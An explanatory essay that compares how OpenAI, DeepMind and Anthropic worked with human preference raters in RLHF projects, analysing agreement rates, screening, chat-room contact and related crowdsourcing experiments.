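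OpenAI kept using direct channels in its next projects. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) adopted quality-control techniques from the 2020 work, and its researchers and raters gave each other feedback over Slack. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), researchers also used Slack to send instructions, gather feedback and discuss tasks. They generally gave about 5% of tasks to ten raters each to compare the raters' answers.

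## Book summaries, WebGPT and InstructGPT

In the 2020 project, a researcher could check a rater's choice by reading one Reddit post and two short summaries. Checking was harder in OpenAI's next three projects, where raters judged summaries of whole novels, answers drawn from the web, and responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. Researchers trained the models in much the same way as before, but the three papers document quite different kinds of contact with raters.

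### Book summaries: raters who knew more than the researchers

For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words, most of them fiction. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Raters judged each summary only against the passage or earlier summaries it was based on.

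Many of the raters had worked on the 2020 project. Researchers often talked with the raters over Slack, a workplace chat service, and the two groups could give each other feedback. The paper's description of this contact mentions no office hours or calls.

A second rater often reviewed a finished task in detail, and the first rater could respond. Raters who were summarizing other people's summaries could also comment on those summaries. These exchanges were between raters, so they don't count as direct channels to researchers, but they let a rater defend a choice that looked like a mistake.

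Having raters check one another made sense because they often knew the books better than the researchers did. For the final test, two raters read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and wrote their own summaries. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, so a researcher checking every judgment would have needed about 480 hours for the reading alone.

The researchers therefore depended on raters to tell them what was wrong with the model. Raters reported that it often confused characters and missed the main point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. One rater noticed that the summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the original trilogy, which suggested that the model was drawing on books from its earlier training. The researchers investigated by changing many names in a Harry Potter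 text, including Voldemort's, and found that the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. It is unclear whether raters sent these reports over Slack or another way.

In the final test, pairs of raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better, which is a high rate. But the summaries came from models of different sizes, trained in different ways, so many of the summaries being compared probably differed clearly in quality. Both raters had also read the whole book, unlike raters making ordinary training comparisons. The figure therefore can't show how much the contact over Slack helped.

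During training, agreement fell when raters had to work from earlier summaries they found less coherent. Asking a researcher would probably not have helped much, since the researcher would have had the same muddled text.

Another problem was that both raters and researchers had tended to choose longer summaries in 2020. More contact between them would not have fixed this, but better instructions may have. The book project's instructions told raters to choose the summary that made better use of its length, even if one used 100 tokens and the other used 200. The researchers found that length then had no significant effect on judgments of quality.

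The researchers also had raters highlight parts of a summary that were inaccurate, incoherent, or covered the text poorly. OpenAI's 2019 team had hoped to learn more from comments of this kind than from choices alone. Training reward models on the highlights first did not improve them, though the researchers called this attempt very exploratory.

### WebGPT: a detailed procedure and a new source of raters

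*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters compared pairs of answers, each supported by passages the model had quoted from web pages. They made about 21,500 comparisons, which took around ten minutes each. Raters also recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they used the browser to answer questions themselves.

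The researchers began with freelancers from Upwork, then used Surge AI to collect more data. Ten people from Upwork provided about 25% of the data, and 46 from Surge provided about 75%. Five people provided about half, so a misunderstanding by any one of them could have affected thousands of labels.

All raters received a video and detailed written instructions. New raters did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers and all raters also completed the same set of about 100 comparisons, which would take one person about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

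The paper's account of data collection mentions no chat room, office hours or calls. Raters may still have had a way to ask questions, since a paper about a model can easily leave out such details. The vendor Surge supplied raters, but it is unclear whether their work also went through Surge. OpenAI's researchers checked trial work and surveyed raters themselves, and they thank 25 Surge raters by name. They clearly knew more about individual raters than OpenAI had in 2019, when it could not see how Scale screened them.

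The instructions also answered many questions that raters might otherwise have asked researchers. Raters only had to judge whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, not whether it was true. For example, if an answer claimed that landlords must return deposits within 30 days and quoted a law firm's website, the rater would decide whether the site was trustworthy and whether the quotation supported the claim, without researching tenancy law. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes the procedure less ambiguous and improves agreement between raters.

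Raters then gave an overall judgment, guided by a rough order of priorities. Unsupported claims mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the main question, whether it added anything helpful, and how coherent it was. Irrelevant material usually mattered least. The 2020 instructions had left raters to learn more of these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. When one person preferred an answer and the other rated the two equally good, the researchers counted half an agreement. In 2020, OpenAI left such comparisons out when it measured agreement between raters and researchers. If one person in each pair had no preference on a fifth of the items, and the two agreed on 80% of the rest, the 2020 method would give 80% and the WebGPT method would give 74% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%).

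Raters agreed with researchers about as often as they agreed with one another, so there is no sign that the raters shared a standard different from the researchers', as the 2019 TL;DR raters seem to have done. But the researchers don't report how often they agreed among themselves, so it is hard to judge how much the raters could have improved.

The published rates also can't show whether the move to Surge helped or hurt, because they combine raters from both sources. If the researchers weighted raters by how much data they provided, an overall rate of 74% could mean 80% for Upwork and 72% for Surge, or 68% for Upwork and 76% for Surge. Even separate rates would be hard to interpret, because the Surge raters joined later, when the researchers had more experience running the task.

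For most of the project, raters could express doubt about a question by flagging it as one that made no sense or that the model should not answer, and then skip the rest of the comparison. Towards the end, the researchers removed these flags because they felt that raters were overusing them. The paper doesn't explain what overuse looked like. Raters may have been avoiding difficult questions, or they may have had a stricter idea of what made sense.

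A flag was a direct channel only if a researcher replied to it. If the researchers had answered even a sample of the flags, as in a question queue, raters could have learned which flags were unnecessary, and the researchers could have learned why raters were using them. For a separate test with new raters, the researchers did keep a similar checkbox, but warned raters in writing to use it sparingly.

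The researchers also surveyed raters three times, once about demonstrations and twice about comparisons. They asked what would make the task more enjoyable, what tools would help, and whether raters had found any shortcuts. The last question could have been useful in 2019, when OpenAI suspected that raters were choosing copied summaries to save time. Some raters might not have admitted it, but others might have mentioned a shortcut they considered harmless.

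Most respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though a significant minority found it repetitive. The survey included only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it would have left out anyone who gave up during the trial because the instructions were confusing.

### InstructGPT: a small team and a shared chat room

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow a much wider range of requests. Most came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and they ranged from writing a short story to explaining code. Raters had to infer what a customer wanted from the text of the request alone. About 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model were labeled "ambiguous". A researcher in the chat room could tell raters how to handle an unclear request, but usually knew no more than they did about what the customer had meant.

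To choose about 40 raters from Upwork and Scale, the researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them about which text was sensitive and about how to rank the model's outputs, with a cutoff of 75% for each. They also scored candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of 6, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choices subjectively.

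The raters who passed went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI adds that researchers guided raters with "informal conversations" and direct feedback on specific examples. None of these accounts reports how many questions raters asked or how quickly researchers answered.

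Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they would have time to communicate closely with each of the raters, who worked full-time. They acknowledged that 40 people could not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

The researchers revised the instructions during the project, especially the confusing or inconsistent parts. Initially, raters marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guesswork about how somebody might use the output. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The paper doesn't specify whether raters' questions prompted this change.

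Raters also had to learn a new order of priorities for the final evaluations. While producing training data, they had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed this order for most evaluation tasks. Raters could still prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine, which left plenty of room for questions about what counted as "much" and "slightly".

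Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. All agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 agreed strongly. They also appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were. This praise appears only in the paper's summary of the survey, since none of the statements they scored was about communication.

The survey is good evidence that some raters valued the contact, but it is probably too favorable overall. About half the team did not respond, and the survey did not include people who had failed the screening test. The respondents were also giving feedback to the organization that paid them. In addition, a rater can find the instructions clear and still misunderstand them.

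### The held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters, the held-out raters, to judge the model's outputs without producing any training data. These raters came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the raters who had produced the training data. The 4.7-point gap is more than twice its combined margin of about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

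This result doesn't fit the expectation that screening and close contact make raters more consistent. But we can't tell from it how contact affected them, because Ouyang and colleagues don't specify whether the held-out raters had access to the chat room or the same onboarding. If they had both, the groups differed mainly in screening. If they had neither, we can't separate the effects of screening, onboarding and contact.

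Screening could even have lowered agreement, because raters who notice different problems may rank outputs differently. The researchers wanted a team that could together recognize sensitive content across many areas, and they considered which topics and groups candidates felt able to judge.

The two groups may also have judged different items. The held-out raters did evaluation work, which included comparing InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, and the better output was often obvious. Most of the training comparisons used outputs from versions of the model that had learned only from human-written examples, so those outputs were probably closer in quality. If the lower figure includes those comparisons, easier items could explain much of the gap. The reversed priorities may also have mattered, since the held-out raters had no habits from earlier training work to unlearn.

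Both figures also measure only agreement between raters, and the held-out raters could have agreed on a standard that the researchers did not share. To test this, OpenAI's researchers would have needed to judge the same items as both groups. The result does show that, on some items, a vendor's unscreened raters can be at least as consistent with one another as a carefully selected team.

### Whose preferences the model learns

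Close contact may also be too effective at teaching raters what researchers want. If researchers select raters who agree with them, write the instructions and answer raters' questions about unclear cases, the labels may be poor evidence of what anyone else prefers, and high agreement between researchers and raters would be a sign of this problem.

Ouyang and colleagues raised this concern about their own work. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers", and cited the instructions and the chat room as reasons. They also listed the raters and OpenAI's customers as influences, and did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

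The chat room mattered most when the instructions didn't settle a case. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, raters were instructed to consider which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task, which left room for a rater's own preference. But if a rater took the case to the chat room, a researcher's preference could replace hers, and everyone else in the room could adopt it.

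InstructGPT's hedging may be an example of a preference passing from researchers to raters to the model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably be completely destroyed. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty. If so, the raters followed their instructions but taught the model to hedge more than the researchers wanted.

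OpenAI partly addressed the concern with held-out raters. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did, so the improvement was not just in satisfying the people who had trained it. But the comparison was easy. GPT-3 answered the cannonball question by saying that pumpkins are strong magnets, and almost anyone would prefer InstructGPT's answer, including people who dislike hedging. A useful test of the researchers' influence would compare outputs, such as a direct answer and a more cautious one, that differ mainly on a point the researchers had taught raters to value.

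In a second experiment, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested whether these could predict the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time for the group left out and 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups they were trained on. (An appendix swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The small drop suggests that the reward models were not just learning the habits of particular people. But all five groups had passed the same screening and could ask questions in the same chat room, so a preference that raters had picked up from the researchers would have carried over between groups.

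Without the direct channel, researchers would still influence the labels by writing the instructions, and they could still screen raters against their own labels. The main change would be in who settles the cases that the instructions don't cover. That might be a vendor's project manager or an individual rater, who may be no more representative of the public than a researcher. Direct contact can also let raters influence researchers, if the researchers are willing to change their minds. Ouyang and colleagues say they amended their instructions to remove confusion and as they better understood what they wanted to measure, but they don't describe raters persuading them to adopt a different standard.

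Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users care about, so for one test they hired new raters who had never seen the full instructions and gave them a much shorter set. These raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers still trusted their trained raters' comparisons more, partly because the shorter instructions made it harder to know what criteria the new raters were using.

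## Agreement in projects with more and with less contact

In their survey of the field, Kaufmann and colleagues credit OpenAI's hands-on relationship with its raters for the high agreement of 2020. Stiennon and colleagues used that phrase to cover detailed instructions and regular feedback on performance as well as answers in the chat room. They attributed the high agreement to their whole procedure, which also included the move to batches. Agreement rose between 2019 and 2020, but it is much less certain how much of the rise came from letting raters talk to researchers.

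### The rise from 2019 to 2020

For Reddit summaries, raters made the same choice as researchers 38% of the time in 2019 and 77% of the time in 2020. These rates overstate the change, because raters picked from four summaries in 2019 and from only two in 2020. The chance-corrected figures are:

researcher and rater, 2019: (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17

researcher and rater, 2020: (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54

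two researchers, 2019: (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.48

two researchers, 2020: (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46

The raters' agreement rose from far below the researchers' level to about the same, while the researchers' agreement with one another barely changed. The raters' rise of 0.37 is more than four times its combined margin of about 0.08, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The true rise may be smaller, though. The 73% estimate for the whole 2020 training set becomes 0.46 after correction, and the 46% in the main text of Ziegler and colleagues would make the 2019 score 0.28. With these less favorable figures, the rise is 0.18.

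Agreement on a choice among four options also isn't fully comparable with agreement on a choice between two, even after correcting for chance. Suppose a post has two good summaries and two bad ones, and everyone can tell good from bad but picks at random between summaries of the same quality. If two people choose the best of all four, they agree half the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.33. If they both see the same two, drawn at random from the four, they get one good and one bad summary two thirds of the time and always agree on those pairs. They agree on half of the other pairs, so their total agreement is 83% and their corrected score doubles to 0.67, even though their judgment hasn't changed.

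The researchers also switched from four options to two, and their corrected agreement score stayed about the same, so the switch probably explains little of the raters' gain. It may still have helped raters more than researchers, since a hurried rater can read two summaries properly more easily than four.

### What else changed

The summaries also differed between the projects. The 2019 sample came from the original GPT-2, while the 77% figure is for summaries from a larger model trained on human-written ones. This could have made the comparisons easier or harder, but it should have affected researchers as well as raters.

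In 2020, the researchers left out comparisons where someone had no preference, which could also have raised agreement. If people forced to choose would have agreed on those comparisons only half the time, and *t* is the share left out, the corrected score for all comparisons would be 0.54 × (1 − *t*). That would fall to the 2019 score of 0.17 only if *t* were about two thirds. The exclusion probably raised the score a little, but it can't explain most of the gain.

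Several other changes affected raters much more than researchers, and any of them could have raised agreement without a chat room. OpenAI limited the 2020 posts to Reddit forums that a general reader could understand, and gave raters a table that translated Reddit slang into ordinary English. The instructions were much more detailed, and new raters went through paid training. Raters could learn a great deal about the researchers' standard from these changes without asking questions.

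OpenAI's custom website may have made shortcuts harder, because raters couldn't check whether a summary copied the post until they had written their "naive interpretations". Hourly pay removed the reward for rushing. Collecting labels in batches gave the researchers time to find careless raters before using their labels. Ziegler and colleagues had proposed batches and slower turnaround in 2019 to fix their own data problems.

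Screening could have had the largest effect, because in 2020 OpenAI tested raters against the researchers' own choices and dismissed those who did badly. If 32% of a pool of raters agreed with researchers at the 2020 level of 0.54, and the other 68% agreed with them no more often than chance, the whole pool would score 0.17 (0.32 × 0.54). Dismissing the 68% would raise the score to 0.54, even if nobody had learned anything. The increase would be the same whether the dismissed raters had been careless or had carefully applied a standard of their own.

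Agreement between raters rose from 0.28 in 2019 to 0.44 in the 2020 training set, while agreement between raters and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.46. If raters had only become more careful, their agreement with one another should have risen at least as much as their agreement with researchers, because they would have applied their own shared standard more consistently. More likely, they also adopted the researchers' standard, or OpenAI selected people who already had it. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two rises is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The chat room is also just one of the ways raters could have learned the standard, along with the instructions, the training and the feedback.

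Stiennon and colleagues mention that their procedures became more rigorous during the project. Agreement rates from before and after each change might have helped separate the effects, but the published rates don't distinguish early work from late.

### GopherCite and Sparrow: tests and tutorials

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, relied on rater selection for GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, recruited raters through a crowdsourcing platform. The raters read two answers to a question, marked whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and then chose the better answer or declared a tie.

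To select raters, the researchers judged 20 comparisons themselves and gave the same 20 to 100 people. They kept the 24 who agreed with their judgments at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, on plausibility, on support and on overall preference. Three more rounds of testing brought the pool to 113 people, who produced all the training data.

The paper mentions no chat room, office hours or calls in its account of how the researchers recruited and checked raters. Before each new experiment, though, raters answered four easy practice questions, then saw the correct answers with reasons. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got more than one wrong.

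A laboratory can therefore require high agreement without any documented direct channel. But 85% was the threshold for entry, and raters may have fallen below it in later work, because a test of 20 comparisons is short. A rater who truly agrees with the researchers on 75% of items will match them on at least 17 out of 20 about 23% of the time. If all 100 raters had been that good, about 23 would have passed on any one judgment by luck. The number who passed the whole test was close to that, at 24, but they had to reach the threshold on three judgments, so luck can't be the full explanation. Still, some of the 24 were probably lucky, and their agreement on later comparisons was probably lower than in the test.

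Practice questions and written definitions also leave some unusual cases unresolved. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The instructions told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, yet the published example is marked "supported". Menick and colleagues recognize that a rater could justify this label, because the slogan comes close to the everyday meaning of support. For this set of questions, they used a wider group of raters who only had to pass the practice questions. If a researcher had been available, someone in that group might well have asked whether a slogan counts as evidence.

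For its next model, Sparrow, DeepMind gave raters narrower questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for a conversational model. In one task, raters saw a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers made each rule short enough to understand on its own, and some rules included exceptions. The rule against financial advice, for example, adds that general questions about investment are fine, which a rater might otherwise have had to ask a researcher about.

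Sparrow's raters also completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether the model had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to ambiguous requirements, and note that raters often lacked the knowledge to judge whether evidence supported a claim. A researcher could clarify an ambiguous rule in a chat room, but a rater who doesn't know enough about the subject may need an expert, because an alignment researcher may know no more than the rater does.

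### Anthropic: a Slack channel and few instructions

Anthropic left far more to its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held conversations with a model. At each turn, they chose the more helpful and honest of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The researchers largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked set.

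Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and the rest from Upwork. The researchers reviewed the most prolific raters on Mechanical Turk and chose which to keep by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by agreement. They hypothesized that good writers would also judge well.

Bai and colleagues invited these selected raters to a Slack channel and emailed them, but they describe the purpose of this contact as ensuring fair pay and letting raters report problems. For instance, when raters pointed out that one type of model took longer to respond, Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

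On about 320 comparisons, raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even if the agreement rate were a few points higher, it would probably still be below the 73% agreement for OpenAI's 2020 training set.

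Raters can have a direct channel to researchers and still often disagree with them. Anthropic did not set out to teach raters a standard over Slack, so the disagreement is little evidence of what that could have achieved. Anthropic also gave raters less instruction than OpenAI did and did not screen them for agreement, so comparing the two laboratories can't isolate the effect of contact.

In one of the disagreements, raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A message in the Slack channel asking everyone to click the links might have helped a good deal.

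Low agreement seems to have done limited damage to the reward model. The largest version agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did. It also chose the intended answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported an average human score of 75% on that set. As in OpenAI's 2020 project, training on many labels probably averaged out much of the raters' inconsistency, though not the mistakes they shared.

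In its three most confident errors on that test, the reward model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it favored an explanation of US presidential elections that put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer, and it was unlike the model outputs used in training, which may be why the reward model preferred it. But raters who don't check facts would also tend to train a reward model to prefer such answers.

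### Why the projects can't be ranked by agreement

The table below gives the published agreement rates for OpenAI's projects, GopherCite and Anthropic's assistant. The rates are not corrected for chance, and dashes mark missing figures. The ranges for 2020 cover different sets of comparisons.

| Project | Year | Source of raters | Documented direct channels | Options per item | Researcher and rater | Two researchers | Two raters |
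|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sentiment | 2019 | Scale | none | 4 | 44% | 62% | 38% |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries | 2019 | Scale | none | 4 | 38% | 61% | 46% |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries | 2020 | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | chat room, office hours, video calls | 2 | 73–77% | 73% | 69–73% |
| OpenAI, book summaries | 2021 | many from the 2020 project | Slack | 2 | – | – | nearly 80% |
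| WebGPT | 2021 | Upwork, Surge | – | 2 | 74% | – | 73% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Upwork, Scale | chat room | 4 to 9, ranked | – | – | 73% (held-out raters: 77%) |
| GopherCite | 2022 | crowdsourcing platform | – | 2, ties allowed | 85% needed for entry | – | – |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Slack, email | 2 | 63% | – | – |

WebGPT has no documented chat room, but its raters agreed with researchers about as often as those in the 2020 project, who could attend office hours. Anthropic's raters had Slack and agreed with researchers much less. The projects gave people very different things to judge, so we can't conclude from this that contact makes no difference. Within the 2020 project, the researchers' agreement with one another varied by about 15 points between the hardest and easiest comparisons, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and WebGPT.

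The researchers also counted ties differently. WebGPT's researchers counted a comparison as half an agreement when one person was undecided. If one in ten comparisons in 2020 had been like this, counting them the same way would have lowered the 77% to about 74%, the same as WebGPT's rate.

Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the rater expressed more than the weakest preference. This should have raised its agreement rate, which makes its 63% look worse next to WebGPT's 74%. The 2019 raters could not declare a tie, so their agreement rates include any guesses they made when two summaries seemed equally good.

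The table gives the rate of agreement between two researchers only for the 2019 and 2020 projects, and without that rate a figure such as Anthropic's is hard to interpret. If Anthropic's researchers would have agreed with one another on only 65% of those conversations, the raters were doing about as well as the researchers, but if they would have agreed on 85%, the researchers had a standard that most of the raters hadn't learned.

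## Experiments that varied feedback, questions and discussion

The laboratories' agreement rates can't isolate the effect of contact. An experiment could isolate it by randomly assigning raters to work with or without a way to reach the researchers and keeping everything else the same. Several crowdsourcing studies came close to this, though most of their workers looked up facts or wrote short texts instead of making preference comparisons.

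### Answers to workers' questions

Manam and Quinn (2018), in *WingIt*, gave 34 short web search tasks with deliberately flawed instructions to 304 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One task asked for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie" without specifying which one. The tasks contained 65 such ambiguities.

Manam and Quinn randomly assigned workers to five conditions. In the baseline, workers had no way to ask for clarification. In the other four, a worker who noticed a problem could either post a question with her best guess at the answer, or rewrite the instructions herself. Half of these workers then waited up to three minutes for the requester, the person who set the task, to confirm or correct the guess. The other half carried on immediately as if the guess were right. Manam and Quinn played the requester themselves.

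| Condition | Correct answers | Ambiguities guessed correctly, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 39% | – |
| Question, no live reply | 41% | 13 |
| Edit, no live reply | 40% | 10 |
| Question, live reply | 63% | 25 |
| Edit, live reply | 64% | 24 |

The percentages are based on 102 answers per condition, so the gain of about 24 points from live replies has a standard error of about 7 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched their own, so the measure is similar to researcher-rater agreement.

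Asking questions without getting a live reply was no better than having no channel. A worker's guess became part of the instructions for later workers, and Manam and Quinn think the wrong guesses did about as much harm as the right ones did good. A wrong guess in a chat room that researchers seldom read could do the same harm while raising agreement between raters.

Workers with live replies still got more than a third of the answers wrong. One reason may be that people ask only about problems they notice. When asked for the price of an iPhone, some workers gave it in US dollars and others in Indian rupees, probably without realizing that the currency was unclear. A requester's presence seemed to encourage questions, since workers made an average of 2.7 queries or edits when they could expect a reply and 1.9 when they couldn't. Live replies also slowed workers down, with a median time per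 task of 173 seconds compared with 136 without them.

A laboratory would probably gain less than 24 points from answering its raters' questions. The WingIt tasks had nearly two planted faults each, and workers earned a bonus for pointing them out. The requesters also knew exactly which film they meant. A researcher can be just as certain whether "accuracy" includes spelling, but may be unsure which of two good summaries is better. The result therefore transfers well to questions about what the instructions mean, but less well to close comparisons.

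On more complex tasks, answering questions can take much more of a requester's time. Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, warn that reaching a mutual understanding "can be more work than it is worth". They compared several ways for requesters and writers to communicate, considering the demands each placed on the requester. In the workflow that Manam and Quinn attribute to them, a worker sends the requester a series of questions before starting, writes a paragraph, and revises it after the requester has rated it. A laboratory could similarly require every rater to send in questions after a trial batch, so that researchers would also hear from raters who are reluctant to interrupt them.

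### Feedback from experts

Researchers can also check raters' work and comment on it without waiting for questions. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 207 Mechanical Turk workers, who each agreed to review six products they owned (*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*). One group received no feedback. A second group assessed their own reviews using a checklist of ten features, such as whether the review compared the product with others. For a third group, a member of the research team completed the same checklist and added comments while the worker was writing the next review.

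An expert rated each review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. The average rating was 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The gain from expert feedback was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the gain from self-assessment was nearly half. The difference between the two kinds of feedback was not statistically significant. Ratings by other Mechanical Turk workers did not differ significantly among the three groups.

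Even these modest gains may not reflect learning. About 47% of workers dropped out when they got no feedback, compared with 61% with expert feedback and 78% with self-assessment. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weaker workers may have left when they realized someone would judge their work. If ratings followed a bell curve and the weakest workers always left first, the extra dropouts alone could account for the whole gain in both groups. That assumption is extreme, and the study also found some evidence of learning. Self-assessors' ratings rose by about 0.25 points with each review, while ratings without feedback stayed flat. Ratings with expert feedback rose by about 0.10 points per review, which was only borderline significant.

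The self-assessment result is encouraging for a laboratory because a good checklist requires far less expert time than the expert assessments, which took about 60 hours. But self-assessors rated their own work 1.8 points higher than the expert did, so a laboratory could not rely on raters to measure how well they had understood its standard. A checklist also helps only with criteria that the researchers have thought to include, and one written by OpenAI in 2019 would probably have left out copying.

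Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, studied a more intensive kind of feedback. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to write multiple-choice questions about short passages, aiming for questions that people could answer but language models often could not. They randomly assigned workers to one of four procedures and collected about 1,500 questions from each.

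In the baseline, workers only wrote questions. In the second procedure, they also explained their reasoning. The other two procedures began with a tutorial, followed by three practice rounds in which workers received feedback and the weakest were dropped. In one, experts did all the grading. In the other, experts graded the first round and then promoted the best 20% of workers to grade the next two.

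The researchers measured success by how much more accurately people answered the questions than the language model RoBERTa did. On questions where all the human judges agreed, the gap was 13.9 percentage points with expert grading, 9.7 with workers' grading, 7.0 in the baseline and 5.5 with explanations. A second language model, UnifiedQA, also did worst on the questions from the expert procedure, but did slightly better on those from the workers' procedure than on the baseline ones.

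This experiment combined feedback with screening, as OpenAI's 2020 project did, so we can't credit feedback alone for the doubling of the gap from 7.0 to 13.9. The comparison between experts and promoted workers is more informative, because both groups of writers went through nearly the same steps and the main difference was who did the judging. The experts applied the grading scheme much more consistently, scoring 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, against 0.33 for the promoted workers. In the procedure that switched to workers' grading, difficulty also rose most after the one practice round that experts had graded.

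This suggests that experienced raters may not apply the researchers' standard reliably when a vendor promotes them to check other people's work, even if they were good at rating. But a vendor could train its checkers better than Nangia and colleagues did. The workers in the study were also writing questions, which leaves much more to comment on than a choice between two outputs. Expert grading took about 30 minutes per worker in each round, which would be manageable for 40 raters but not for thousands.

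The procedure with explanations failed partly because many workers didn't take it seriously. About 48% of the sampled explanations were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial. Researchers who ask raters to justify their choices would therefore need to read at least some of the explanations.

### Acting on what raters say

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tried to improve preference comparisons using feedback from raters. They interviewed six in-house raters who had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries, and asked what made the work difficult. They then built an interface with more readable text and a tool for highlighting words that appeared in both an article and its summaries. The raters judged summaries of 500 articles with each version of the interface, with three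 raters per article.

Average agreement between raters (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The researchers changed the task at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that listening to the raters was a mistake. With the new interface, raters ranked as many of the best summaries as they wished instead of picking one. They were also new to the interface, and their agreement had risen to 0.52 by the last 100 judgments. The study would have been easier to interpret if half the raters had used the new interface for the old task.

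All the raters said the highlighting tool was useful, but one never used it, and another made more than a quarter of all the highlights. Gooding and colleagues suggest that people may feel they need to praise a new tool to keep their jobs. This is a problem for direct channels in general, because the person asking for a rater's opinion may also decide whether to keep employing her. When the questions are about a tool, researchers can check raters' answers against how they use it.

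### High agreement without contact

A laboratory could avoid most of this work by testing many people and keeping those who already give consistent answers. Zhang, Mille and colleagues did this on Mechanical Turk in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2023). They gave 200 experienced workers written training with examples, then asked them to judge three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to the article. Only 26 passed an attention check and made no more than one mistake by the researchers' ratings. Twelve of the 26 then completed ten longer tasks, which gave the researchers a pool of qualified workers for about $43 each.

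Eight of the twelve finished a further task, scoring from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers, and achieving this did not require researchers to answer any questions.

But the screened workers' agreement did not guarantee that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues concluded was too wide to show whether the two sets of scores were correlated.

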